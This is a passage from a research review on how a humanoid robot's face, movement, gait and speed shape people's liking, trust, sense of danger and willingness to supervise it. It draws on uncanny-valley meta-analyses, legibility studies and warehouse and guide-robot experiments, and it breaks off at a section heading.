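The category confusion explanation is that people feel uneasy when they can't decide whether they are looking at a person or a thing. If so, the faces that are hardest to classify should be the most disliked. Mathur, Reichling and colleagues tested this in *Uncanny but not confusing*, using photographs of 122 robots and 60 people. Their 358 participants, in four countries, rated how human each face looked, from −100 (extremely mechanical) to +100 (extremely human-like). In separate sessions, they rated how friendly or creepy each one would be to deal with, and quickly sorted the faces into robots and humans while software tracked the mouse. The cursor tends to waver between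 the buttons when someone is torn between two answers.

Participants were evenly split on whether faces scoring about +42 were robots or humans, and on average they didn't dislike these faces. They most disliked faces scoring about −24, which almost everyone classified as robots. Confusion over categories therefore seems a poor explanation for the dislike.

Another explanation is that people react to mismatched features, such as mechanical eyes in an otherwise human face. Two faces that look equally human overall could get very different reactions if the parts of one match better. In Pinney and colleagues' study, 80 percent of participants disliked realistic human eyes on a plainly mechanical robot, which fits this explanation. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) cites an earlier review by Kätsyri and colleagues that found strong support for it. But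 *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) found that swapping features between faces had no significant effect on average. Distorting a face's proportions had the largest effect of any method, which suggests that people may be reacting to a wrongly assembled face rather than to a mixture of human and machine.

Mori suspected that the reaction comes from an instinct for self-preservation that protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses. Later versions of this idea propose that an almost-human thing looks diseased or reminds people that they will die. If so, it should provoke disgust and make people keep their distance, and a sickly-looking robot should bother people more than a healthy-looking one. Diel and colleagues found an effect on disgust, but it was the smallest of the significant effects when they grouped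 the measures by what each was meant to capture. Corpses and zombies are also poor evidence for the valley, because people may find them eerie for being dead rather than for being almost human.

The fourth explanation, proposed by Gray and Wegner, is that people find a machine uncanny when it seems to have conscious experiences, and a human uncanny when they seem to lack them. On this view the body isn't essential, and one of their tests used only a written description of a supercomputer. However, when Stein and colleagues showed 134 people virtual agents that varied in both body and mind, participants found a human-like body controlled by a simple algorithm the eeriest. They seem to have been reacting more to a mismatch between body and mind than to a machine with too much mind.

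More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different advice. A designer could fix mismatched eyes without making the robot less human-like, but changing the eyes would do little to help if the robot disturbs people by talking about its feelings.

### How good is the evidence for the valley?

*Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs) pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of robots. It included only real robots, shown in person or in pictures and videos, and only studies that used the same questionnaire for human-likeness and liking. Liking rose with human-likeness and then levelled off without falling. But almost none of the robots averaged above 3.5 out of 5 for human-likeness, so the studies barely covered the range where Mori expected liking to drop. A third of the evaluations were of one small humanoid, NAO. The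 meta-analysis therefore supports the initial rise in liking that Mori predicted, but can't confirm or rule out the later drop.

Diel and colleagues combined 247 effects from 72 studies and found a large average difference, with a Hedges' *g* of 1.01 (*g* is *d* corrected for small samples). Less precise studies tended to report bigger effects, which can happen when small studies with null results go unpublished. Without the 66 least precise effects, *g* fell to 0.68.

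That average also combines two comparisons. The difference between the first peak and the valley was 0.64, and the difference between the valley and a real human was 1.34. For a manufacturer choosing between a mechanical-looking robot and an almost-human one, 0.64 is the relevant figure, because nobody can yet build a robot that reaches the second peak. The larger figure may partly reflect that people find other people warmer and more familiar than any machine.

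The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to. Diel and colleagues included blended and distorted faces that no company would put on a robot, whereas Mara and colleagues left such images out. Diel and colleagues' analysis also included only one paper in which people met robots and androids face to face, and the effect in that paper wasn't significant.

Photographs of real robots do show a valley, though not quite where Mori drew it. In the study of 182 faces, Mathur and colleagues estimated these points on the curve:

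| Point on the curve | Human-likeness (−100 to +100) | Likability (−100 to +100) |
|---|---|---|
| First peak | −81 | −18 |
| Bottom of the valley | −24 | −67 |
| Second peak | +93 | +60 |

Even at the first peak, people mildly disliked the faces, so Mori's advice to stop there may avoid the worst reactions without making people like the robot much. The bottom of the valley was also well to the mechanical side of the scale, which matters because many more robots look slightly human than almost human.

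This curve is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis by Mara and colleagues. If both human-likeness scales ran from 0 to 100, the bottom of the valley would be at about 38 and the median robot in the meta-analysis at about 40. Yet people liked those robots, rating them a median of 3.9 out of 5. The scales aren't really interchangeable, but the difference in liking is still large enough to need explaining. One likely reason is that participants in the meta-analysis mostly saw whole, moving robots, whereas Mathur and colleagues showed still photographs of expressionless faces and asked directly about creepiness. A designer therefore can't tell from a robot's overall human-likeness whether people will find it eerie.

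### Do people trust eerie robots less?

Maya Mathur and David Reichling had earlier tried to measure trust through behaviour. They collected photographs of 80 real robot faces, and 342 people rated how friendly or creepy each would be to deal with. The ratings formed a valley. Other participants then played an investment game, choosing how much imaginary money to give the pictured robot. The money tripled, and the robot supposedly decided how much to return. Players gave less to robots that looked somewhat human than to mechanical-looking ones, and they gave the most to the most human-like.

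Sources disagree about how much this result shows. Alipour and colleagues call it perhaps the strongest evidence that the valley lowers trust, and say it held whatever emotion the robots displayed and recurred in digitally composed faces. But *When Does an Android Become a Creepazoid?*, in Discover, reports that the valley in the amount of money entrusted disappeared when the researchers looked only at unemotional faces. In the digitally composed faces, only the valley in liking recurred. The paper's highlights, reproduced by Bownds (2015), say only that the valley "may subtly alter" trusting behaviour. Diel and colleagues found a significant effect when they grouped measures of trust together, but not for the money entrusted in the game. The effect on liking therefore looks reliable, but the effect on trusting behaviour may depend on whether a robot seems to be smiling.

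The game also measures a specific kind of trust, which is trust in the partner's intentions. A player who holds back money expects the partner to keep it, but this is little evidence of whether the same player would expect the robot to drop a basket.

Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of the valley and trust, of which 25 used robots and most of the rest used virtual characters. Forty-one tested whether the two were linked:

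| What the study measured | Studies that tested a link | Direct effect | Conditional or indirect effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or trustworthiness | 17 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Competence, acceptance, credibility and similar | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Intentions, such as following advice | 17 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| All | 41 | 17 | 24 | 10 |

(Some studies count in two columns.)

Eeriness seems to be linked to lower trust most often when researchers ask people directly about trust, and less often when they ask whether the robot is competent or whether people would use it. The table counts studies without weighing their size or quality and uses each study's interpretation of its results, so it can't show how large any effect is.

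When the effect is conditional, it often depends on the robot's job or the person judging it. Jung and colleagues showed 505 people five humanoids, described either as tutors or as hotel clerks. Trust dipped for the intermediate designs in both jobs, but less for tutors, perhaps because people care more about expertise in a tutor. Tu and colleagues found a dip in trust among younger and middle-aged adults, but people aged 60 to 87 trusted robots more the more human they looked.

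None of the 53 studies measured trust through behaviour while people interacted with an agent in real time. In 42, people only looked at pictures, videos or transcripts, and 46 relied entirely on self-reports. Only one was set in industry. The review therefore does not show whether people would watch an eerie robot less closely.

### Disliking a robot, doubting its skill and suspecting its motives

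A widely used definition by Mayer and colleagues divides trust into beliefs about another's ability, benevolence and integrity. A supervisor can dislike a robot without doubting any of the three, and several experiments suggest that people do separate dislike from distrust. Dai and MacDorman had 441 people consult a virtual doctor, who seemed eerier as a 3D animation than as a cartoon or a real person. The eeriness did not significantly affect how competent the doctor seemed or whether people intended to follow the advice, but a good bedside manner made them more willing to follow it. In the experiment by Stein and colleagues, people found the human-like agents eerier but also more useful.

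Alipour and colleagues report that Liao and colleagues found more human-like collaborative robots seemed both more competent and more threatening, and that this sense of threat made people less willing to accept them. However, the participants were students rather than factory workers.

Disliking a robot, doubting its skill and being suspicious of it would each affect the checking rule from the first section differently. In that section, a missed failure was a loss of 100 units, a check was a loss of 3, and the threshold was 0.97.

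Suppose a supervisor finds the robot unpleasant to look at but doesn't change their estimate of its reliability. The unpleasantness makes checking more of a burden. If it adds 1 unit to that burden, the threshold for no longer checking falls to 0.96, and a supervisor who puts the robot's reliability at 0.965 stops checking. Eeriness would then weaken oversight without raising trust. Some indirect evidence supports this. Diel and colleagues found that people spent less time looking at uncanny images and tended to avoid them, but found no significant effect on how often people cut an encounter short. It is unknown whether a supervisor paid to watch an eerie robot looks away from it.

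Doubts about the robot's skill have the opposite effect. A supervisor starts checking the robot's work when its unpleasant face lowers their estimate of its reliability from 0.98 to 0.96. If the true reliability is 0.95, the supervisor was over-trusting the robot and the new estimate happens to be more accurate. If it is 0.99, the checking is wasted effort.

Suspicion of the robot's motives is more complicated, because a supervisor who thinks a robot means harm may expect its failures to be worse as well as more frequent. If they put the loss from a missed failure at 200 rather than 100, the threshold rises to 0.985, and they check a robot that they believe to be 98 percent reliable. They may also find a run of successful checks less reassuring, since an ill-intentioned worker could behave well only while someone was looking. And they may watch for the wrong things, such as signs of hostility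 rather than a worn gripper. (Fear of being hurt by a robot is a separate matter, because a clumsy robot can hurt someone without seeming to mean it.)

A single trust score mixes these reactions. If an android scores half a point lower than a mechanical robot, its supervisors might check it less, check it more or switch it off, depending on why it scored lower.

### Are today's humanoids in the valley?

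Many current humanoids have a blank panel or a few lights where a face would be, and some have no face at all. They are clearly not human, so they belong on the first hill of Mori's original curve, near the toy robot. The later curve from Mathur and colleagues is less reassuring, because its lowest point was among faces that people readily recognised as robots. But every robot in their set had a face, so the curve doesn't show where a robot without one would fall.

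The proposed causes of eeriness lead to different predictions about faceless robots. Category confusion predicts no eeriness, because a faceless robot is clearly a machine. Disease avoidance predicts little, because plastic and metal don't look ill. Mismatched features could make a robot with a blank head eerie if it walks and gestures just like a person. If eeriness comes from attributing a mind to a machine, the robot's speech and behaviour may matter more than its head, and a faceless robot that seemed to cower from people could unsettle them.

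Most working humanoids are probably outside the classic uncanny valley, though this is an inference from studies of other robots. Androids with silicone skin and realistic eyes are the most likely to be eerie, and few of the real robots that researchers have studied look that human. The more likely problem for supervisors of working humanoids is that a roughly human shape makes a robot seem more capable than it is, as discussed in the last section.

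Makers of companion robots can also avoid the valley by not imitating people. *Anime, Animal or Animal Crossing?* (Yip and Macdonald, 2026) compared designs for Qoobo, a cushion-like robot with a wagging tail. Twenty-four volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets that overlaid different faces and sounds on the real robot (University of Glasgow, *Research could guide the future design of social robots*, 2026). The five faces were animal-like, robot-like, emoji-style, anime-style and a pair of eyes, and the five kinds of sound included cat noises, human-like voices and music.

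Volunteers liked the animal-like faces and sounds, which matched Qoobo's body, and they ranked the anime-style faces just as highly. Yip suggested that anime faces could express more than a real animal's without feeling uncanny. Human-like sounds conveyed emotion more clearly than animal sounds, but people liked them less. Volunteers said that reading the robot's emotions correctly was very important to them, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred. This suggests that what people say they want from a robot may not be a reliable guide to designing one.

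Animal-like designs can also fall into the uncanny valley, and a badly made animal can apparently be as eerie as a badly made person. Diel and colleagues found four studies that used images of animals, with an average effect of 1.94, nearly twice the overall figure.

The Glasgow volunteers judged emotional appeal, not trust, and Qoobo, a cushion with a wagging tail, does no work that needs supervision. Still, some of them felt that "animalese", the nonsense speech from the video game *Animal Crossing*, made the robot seem more intelligent than the other sounds did. The sounds carried no information about what Qoobo could do, so people can overestimate even a robot that looks nothing like a person.

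## What do people read into a robot's gait and movement?

A robot's movement can show people what it is about to do and can also make it seem skilled, careful or alive. People find out within seconds whether they guessed the next action correctly, but they may work beside a robot for months without finding out whether it is careful. Experiments show fairly clearly that well-designed movement helps people guess what a robot will do next. Its effects on trust are smaller and less consistent, and hardly anyone has tested whether a robot's gait changes how closely people watch it.

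### Predictability and legibility

Suppose a robot reaches for one of two cups. Its movement is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it quickly reveals the goal to someone who doesn't know it. Pagliarani and colleagues define both using a model of a human observer's expectations. For a path of *N* steps,

predictability = (1/*N*) × log *p*(whole path | known goal)

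where *p* is the probability that the observer would give to that path. The result is an average per step, and in the example below a value closer to zero means a more predictable movement. For legibility, they take the probability that the observer gives to the true goal at each moment and average it over the reach:

legibility = weighted average over time of *p*(true goal | path so far)

The weights shrink as the reach goes on, because recognising the goal early is more useful than recognising it late.

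Suppose the robot's target is the right-hand cup and the reach has three steps. Before the reach begins, the observer thinks either cup is equally likely to be the target. In each of the first two steps, the observer expects the hand to go straight ahead with probability 0.80, to veer towards whichever cup is the target with probability 0.18, and to veer towards the other cup with probability 0.02. In the third step, the hand closes on the target cup.

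| | Direct reach | Exaggerated reach |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Straight, straight, close on cup | Right, right, close on cup |
| Probability of the path if the goal is known | 0.80 × 0.80 × 1 = 0.64 | 0.18 × 0.18 × 1 = 0.032 |
| Predictability | −0.15 | −1.14 |
| Probability of the true goal after each step | 0.50, 0.50, 1 | 0.90, 0.99, 1 |
| Legibility, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

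Someone who waits until they are 90 percent sure of the robot's goal could act after one step of the exaggerated reach, but only after all three steps of the direct one. To someone who already knew the goal, however, the exaggerated path was about 20 times less probable than the direct path.

This matters for oversight because supervisors and bystanders often know different things. A supervisor who has seen the work schedule knows which cup comes next, and may mistake a wide swing of the robot's arm for a fault. A bystander who hasn't seen the schedule benefits from the swing because it shows which cup the robot is reaching for, so no single path is best for both people.

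Both measures also depend on estimating the observer's expectations accurately. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest estimating them from movements that people demonstrate, then giving more weight to movements that people let the robot finish without stepping in. This is practical, but it has a weakness when people already over-trust the robot, because an observer who never steps in would make every movement look expected, including those that should have worried them.

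### Does legible movement help people work with a robot?

The best-known test is *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups while the participant collected the matching ingredients, so anyone who recognised the cup early could start early. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot. One moved predictably, one moved legibly, and the third moved "functionally", meaning that its arm reached the cup without hitting anything but could twist and wander on the way. The researchers generated several functional paths and deliberately used the least legible, so the path they tested was probably worse than a typical one. Every reach took the same time.

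When the cups stood close together, people inferred the robot's goal in 33 percent less time with legible movement than with predictable movement. When the cups were further apart, legible movement made no difference, because the direct path was already clear enough. Inferring the goal sooner didn't make the whole task significantly faster. Some participants guessed the cup early but then looked back to check the robot, which used up part of the time they had gained.

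People didn't feel safer with legible movement than with predictable movement, and they didn't trust the robot significantly more. Functional movement scored lower than both on every scale, including trust. The experiment comes close to isolating the effect of movement, since the robot fetched the same cups in the same amount of time. Still, the lower trust may have been reasonable, because a partner whose goal is hard to guess is harder to work with.

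Participants' behaviour changed less than their ratings. A few leaned back from the wandering arm, but people generally kept working while it moved, and they complained about coordination rather than danger. Dragan and colleagues suspect that being in a laboratory led participants to over-trust the robot.

Participants also tended to rate the legible movement as more predictable, although it was less direct. Sixteen other people watched videos without doing the task, and in about 70 percent of their choices they picked the predictable movement as closer to what they had expected. People who work with a robot may therefore call it predictable when they mean that it is easy to work with, which is a problem for any study that measures predictability with a questionnaire.

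In the checking rule from the first section, legible movement mainly makes checking easier. If a glance at the arm takes 1 unit of effort instead of 3, the threshold rises from 0.97 to 0.99, so it becomes worth checking even robots that the supervisor already believes are very reliable. But a glance catches only errors in what the robot is reaching for, such as the wrong basket. The supervisor can't tell from it whether the robot is about to drop the basket.

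Movement is also a fairly weak signal compared with words. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of the four-legged robot Spot and asked them what it would do next. In some videos, Spot leaned or stretched an arm in the direction it was about to go, or bowed to let a pedestrian pass. In others, it used lights, speech or a text display.

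| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

With six possible answers, people who saw no signal did no better than chance, yet they were moderately confident, averaging about 4.7 out of 7. Body movement tripled accuracy but lowered confidence to about 4.2, which suggests that it also reduced over-confidence. Trust in Spot to move safely around people did not differ significantly between the signals. The videos probably made the text seem more effective than it would be in practice, because the display was enlarged and nobody had to read it from across a noisy street.

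Viewers who saw two conflicting signals were no less confident than viewers who saw no signal. In one such conflict, Spot's display showed a right turn while its body turned left.

People who work near robots seem to prefer explicit signals. Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* combines five small studies from Amazon warehouses, where wheeled robots move carts among human workers. In one, workers acted out encounters by playing the robots themselves. Those playing a robot waved or pretended to flash a blinker, as a car would. None used legible movement, such as turning earlier than necessary. Legible movement could still help in a warehouse, because people can benefit from a cue they wouldn't think to ask for.

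### Abilities that people infer from movement

The Amazon workers also drew conclusions about what the robots could do. In another of the studies, 16 workers thought aloud as they walked behind and towards a robot about four feet tall. One watched it steer round obstacles and said that safety was "its concern". Another saw it stop for no apparent reason and concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person.

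That worker had no information about whether the robot could detect people. Good brakes help only if the robot detects the person in its way, and a sudden stop doesn't always mean that it sensed something correctly. Fraune and Knepper note that the robots sometimes mistook reflections on the floor for objects, and that their safety systems made them slow down or stop unexpectedly. The worker may have taken a sensing error as evidence that the robot was safe.

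Hesitation is just as hard to interpret. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot may hesitate because it is being cautious, giving way, replanning its route or failing. A supervisor ought to wait in the first three cases and step in if the robot has failed. With a human colleague, the supervisor could usually tell the reason from their face or ask.

Erratic movement can even make a robot seem more intelligent. Some of Dragan and colleagues' participants thought the wandering arm was searching for something, and one said the robot had "tricked me". A couple rated this version the most intelligent of the three. The path actually came from an algorithm that extends random branches through space until one reaches the goal. A supervisor who sees a purpose in such a movement, or in a mistake, could be slower to stop the robot when they should.

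Workers at Amazon wanted the robots to show that they were sensing their surroundings, by pausing briefly when they detected a person or turning to "look both ways" before entering an intersection. A pause would be useful if the robot's person detector triggered it. If the robot made the same movement at every corner, whether or not its sensors were working, the movement would reassure people without indicating whether the robot had detected them.

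### Does smooth or lifelike movement raise trust?

A few experiments have varied how a robot moves while keeping its task the same. *Effects of form and motion on judgments of social robots' animacy, likability* (Castro-González, Admoni and Scassellati, 2016) also varied how much of the robot people could see. Participants played ten rounds of noughts and crosses against Baxter, a two-armed factory robot. Some saw only one arm, with a curtain hiding the rest, while others saw both arms, the torso and the head. The arm moved either smoothly or along disjointed, indirect paths. The robot also cheated once in each session, because earlier work had found that cheating makes a robot seem more alive, and the researchers worried that everyone would otherwise give it the lowest possible score.

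Smooth movement made the robot more likeable whether or not people could see its whole body. It made the robot seem more alive only when they could see the whole body, and in that case it also made the robot more disturbing. The experiment also measured trustworthiness, but the published summary of its results doesn't mention any effect on it.

These results only partly fit Mori's claim that movement raises the peaks on either side of the uncanny valley and deepens the valley itself. Baxter is plainly a machine, so it should be on the first peak, where lifelike movement should make people like it more. The lifelike movement did this, but it also made the robot more unpleasant, which Mori's single scale of affinity can't easily represent. The experiment doesn't directly test the claim, because the robot moved in every condition and a direct test would also need a robot that stayed still.

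Castro-González and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study by Saygin and colleagues that compared videos of a person, a mechanical-looking robot, and an android that looked human but moved mechanically. The android produced a distinct response. Saygin and colleagues interpreted it as the brain's reaction to a wrong prediction, since the human body had led viewers to expect human movement, and suggested that this reaction might underlie the uncanny valley. In the Baxter experiment, by contrast, the smooth movement was the disturbing one. A mismatch may explain that result too, because Baxter looks far less human than an android, so smooth movement may have seemed out of place. Neither study shows whether people would rely less on a robot whose body and movement don't match.

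Smoothness alone has had inconsistent effects. *Human-Robot Trust* (2013), a student thesis, describes experiments by van den Brule and colleagues that compared smooth with trembling movements. The difference affected how trustworthy the robot seemed in films, but not in immersive virtual reality. One possible explanation, raised in the thesis, is the length of the task. Another is that people in virtual reality had more to attend to than the robot's movement. If so, the film results would overstate how much a tremor matters to a busy supervisor. A tremor can be a symptom of a worn joint or a badly tuned motor, so people who trust a trembling robot less aren't necessarily making a mistake.

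Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues tested a subtler change with a real robot in *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2019). Thirty-eight people helped tidy a house at the University of Hertfordshire by putting cups in the basket of a wheeled robot called Fetch. On half of the trips, Fetch sped up and slowed down at a constant rate, as most robots do. On the other half, it started and stopped gradually, a technique called "slow in, slow out" that animators use to make characters look alive. Participants thought the experiment was about handing over objects, so they had no special reason to focus on the robot's movement.

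| Scale (1 to 5) | Constant acceleration | Slow in, slow out |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 2.84 | 2.83 |
| Animacy | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| Likeability | 3.59 | 3.71 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.57 | 3.51 |
| Perceived safety | 3.93 | 3.98 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The Fetch robot is heavy enough that its momentum smoothed its starts and stops in both conditions, so participants may have had little difference to notice.

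A malfunction seems to have made more of an impression. Fetch's navigation software sometimes registered the robot as stuck and made it turn on the spot before continuing. This happened on 17 of the 76 gradual trips but only 4 of the others, and many participants mentioned it. On average, participants rated the robot's predictability at 3.70 on the gradual trips and 3.96 on the others. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the turning caused this difference, but they found the difference by looking through individual questions afterwards and don't draw a firm conclusion from it. If they are right, people noticed a fault more readily than a change of style, as a supervisor should.

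Some evidence suggests that a robot's movement can affect people's decisions as well as their ratings. In *Human-Likeness of Feedback Gestures Affects Decision Processes and Subjective Trust* (Parenti, Lukomski and colleagues, 2022), people made a series of choices while a virtual robot reacted to how well they were doing. The human-likeness of the robot's gestures affected both how people made decisions and how much they said they trusted it. But a gesture that responds to someone's performance is very different from a walk, and it may influence people for reasons unrelated to how competent the robot seems.

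### What people make of a robot's gait

Gait is easier to study than most features of a robot's form because researchers can change it in software without changing the body. In *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People*, Kim, Walker and colleagues (2025) compared two gaits on a four-legged robot about the size of a Labrador. Eighteen people who were blind or had low vision held its harness and walked the same indoor route twice, once with each gait. One gait came from the manufacturer's model-based controller, which plans steps using a mathematical model of the robot. The other came from reinforcement learning, in which software learned by trial and error in simulation, with a penalty for noisy footfalls.

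| Average rating (1 to 5) | Learned gait | Model-based gait |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 4.59 | 3.75 |
| Noise | 2.81 | 3.64 |
| Compliance | 2.44 | 3.00 |

Compliance here means how readily the robot changes course when pushed or pulled. Most participants who had a preference wanted less compliance, because a robot that gave way easily seemed a less reliable guide. One participant said the model-based gait was "too loose, felt lost", while the learned gait "felt more confident".

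The robot seemed confident because it held its course firmly, but that is no evidence that the course was right. An experimenter decided where the robot went, whichever gait it used.

Three participants preferred the model-based gait because it let them stop or redirect the robot, such as when a door was closing. For someone holding a harness, pulling back is the main way to overrule the robot. The other gait, which most people liked better and which felt more reliable, was therefore harder to overrule. Kim and colleagues recommend letting users adjust how strongly the robot resists. That would help, though a user who trusted the robot too much might choose the setting that made its mistakes hardest to correct.

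The two gaits also differed in noise, and four of the twelve people who preferred the learned gait gave noise as their reason. Some wanted the robot to make a little noise so they would know where it was. Because participants judged the gaits largely by touch and sound, the results may not apply to a sighted supervisor watching from across a factory.

Two-legged robots can now walk in a way that looks convincingly human, but the resemblance is partly superficial. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the Unitree G1, a widely used humanoid, with 22 adults at 28 speeds. The robot's hip and knee angles followed much the same pattern as a person's, with correlations typically above 0.8. Its ankle angles matched less well, as did the forces and energy at its joints. People push off with their ankles, helped by springy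 tendons, while the G1 got far more of its power from its knees.

| Speed (metres per second) | Similarity of joint patterns (1 = same shape) | Left–right difference in work, robot | Left–right difference in work, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 3.37 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The similarity score combines joint angles, forces and power. The work columns compare how much energy the left and right legs produce and absorb. At the slowest speed, the imbalance between the robot's legs was about 11 times that between the people's legs. The people walked on a treadmill and the robot on a floor, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

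The robot's walk is more like a person's in the visible swing of its hips and knees than in the forces and energy, which are hidden from an onlooker. Someone who has watched a humanoid walk normally may assume that it would also recover from a slip like a person. Feng and colleagues didn't test slips, but their results give little reason to assume this. The robot's gait was also least human at low speeds, so a humanoid that slowed down near people, as the Amazon workers wanted, would use its least human gait around them.

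None of these studies measured whether a robot's gait changes how much people rely on it. Feng and colleagues had no human observers, and Kim and colleagues asked people which gait they preferred without testing whether they would follow the robot into a mistake. Cohen and colleagues, who tested Spot's posture as a signal, note that few experiments have isolated posture and gait even for that purpose. Researchers could easily test the effect on reliance by giving the guide robot two gaits with the same speed, noise and compliance, having it head for an obstacle a few times, and recording how soon people pull back. Until then, the claim that a fluent gait makes people supervise a robot less carefully is a reasonable guess.

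### Why a fluent walk is weak evidence of good judgement

In November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented IRON, a humanoid that walked so fluidly that some viewers suspected there was a person inside. The company had it cut open on stage to prove that there was only machinery inside. This could not show how much the robot decided for itself, because a person can control a robot from another room.

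A person's steady walk is some evidence of good judgement, since people who are drunk, exhausted or ill often walk badly. But a humanoid robot's walking and judgement can depend on largely separate software. Nguyen and colleagues describe GR00T N1, a control system in which one module interprets images and language 10 times a second while another produces movements 120 times a second. In Helix, another system, the software that controls the joints runs about a thousand times a second, far faster than the part that reasons about the task. Balance corrections have to be fast because a late one can make the robot fall. Developers can therefore improve a robot's walk a great deal without improving its ability to notice a person or recognise a bad instruction.

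A supervisor can treat a good walk as evidence of good judgement only if robots with good judgement tend to walk better than robots without it. There may be a slight connection, since a company that builds one part well may build others well too. Bad movement is probably more informative, since a stagger or tremor may come from a fault.

Smooth movement is also poor evidence that a collision would be harmless. Pagliarani and colleagues explain that a soft-looking robot can still injure someone through its speed, the effective mass behind the moving part, a narrow point of contact or energy stored in its springs. An arm that swings smoothly and fast may hit harder than one that moves slowly and jerkily.

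Remote control makes it even harder to assess a robot's judgement from its movement. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (Grandia, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes two-legged Disney robots, 66 centimetres tall, that walk with a lifelike gait and respond to an audience in unscripted shows. Each robot has its own human operator, who uses a two-joystick controller to decide where it goes, where it looks and when it acts out an emotion. Software trained by reinforcement learning turns those commands into steps and keeps the robot upright. Grandia and colleagues say that similar components could go into autonomous robots. Such a robot could walk the same way whether its commands came from a person or a program, so observers could not tell from its gait which was in charge.

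Disney presents its robots as entertainment and openly describes how they work, but audiences don't always know when a person is controlling a robot. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests. People were partly controlling the robots remotely, but some guests assumed the robots were acting on their own. Researchers sometimes hide the operator deliberately. Castro-González and colleagues put an operator behind a curtain to start each game and tell the Baxter robot when it was its turn, so that participants wouldn't realise a person was involved.

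A demonstration under remote control can still be good evidence of what a robot's body can do, but it is a mistake to credit the robot with the operator's judgement. Suppose a humanoid succeeds 98 percent of the time with an operator and 95 percent without one. A factory manager who has seen only the operated version, and takes it for autonomous, will believe the robot is 98 percent reliable and won't check its work once the robot arrives, as in the case of over-trust worked through in the first section. The manager couldn't tell the difference from the robot's walk, which would look the same as it did in the demonstration.

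## What makes a robot look threatening, and do people act on it?

People feel less safe near a robot that moves fast, holds its body high, comes straight at them or changes course suddenly. Most of these effects are small, and people who report feeling less safe often don't move any differently around the robot. Fear is also a poor indicator of danger, because a legged robot that looks friendly can still fall on someone.

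### Fear of injury and fear of replacement

A worker who calls a robot threatening may mean that it could hit them or that it could take their job. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues separated "realistic" threats to jobs, resources and safety from threats to human identity, the sense that people are unique. In their 2016 experiment, people found a very lifelike android more threatening than a mechanical-looking humanoid, but only after hearing that such robots could outperform humans.

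The robot that most threatens people's jobs may not be the one that most threatens their safety. A slow, wheeled cart that never hurts anyone may replace more workers than a humanoid that often falls over. The two fears also call for different remedies, since keeping the robot at a distance won't reassure a worker who expects to lose their job. Because "realistic" threat covers both jobs and safety, a high score doesn't show which of them people have in mind.

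*The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) presents a 12-question measure of the fear of being hurt by a robot. The questions cover how nervous people feel, how alert they are, how menacing the robot seems and how badly it might injure them. Alertness is often desirable for oversight, so a design that lowers the total score could be making people less watchful as well as less afraid. Researchers can tell these effects apart by scoring the four parts separately.

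### Speed, size and path

Molan and colleagues tried their questionnaire on 21 people who watched Spot, the four-legged robot, carry a screwdriver towards them and drop it about a metre away. When Spot walked at 2 metres per second instead of 0.5, the average danger rating went from 2.09 to 2.37 out of 6, a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers had explained the safety systems beforehand, which probably kept both ratings low.

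Two virtual reality studies by Haney, Ammons and Choi, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, each tested 56 people with experience of factory, warehouse or stockroom work. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* (2026), participants loaded boxes onto a wheeled warehouse robot. In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (2025), participants sorted blocks across a table from a robot arm. The two groups were probably the same people, because their ages and work histories match exactly.

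| Comparison | Fear in the first condition (1 to 6) | Fear in the second condition (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot at 0.5 or 1.5 metres per second | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| Wheeled robot at 1.5 metres per second, on a straight path or round the end of a shelf | 1.05 | 1.29 |
| Robot arm turning at 60 or 180 degrees per second | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Small or large robot arm | 1.35 | 1.44 |

The wheeled robot's speed frightened people only when it came round the end of a shelf, where they probably couldn't see it as well. The robot's height, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, made no significant difference to fear or trust. Haney and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people felt less safe when a taller physical robot approached them. The researchers suggest that height may matter less when people are working with the robot, or know it is virtual and can't hurt them.

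On the curved path, people trusted the wheeled robot most at the middle speed and described it as less reliable and less consistent when it went slower or faster. The robot's speed had no significant effect on their average walking speed, although the small virtual-reality room may have limited their movements.

People's comfort also depends on when a robot moves aside and how close it passes. *Look Further* (2026) describes a pilot study in which ten people met a delivery robot in a corridor. They felt less safe when it swerved abruptly two or four metres away. They preferred it to move aside earlier, but some found it confusing when it did so at ten metres, and the researchers settled on eight. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) cites research in which the closer a robot passed, the less comfortable pedestrians felt and the more they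 did to avoid it.

### How close people let a robot come

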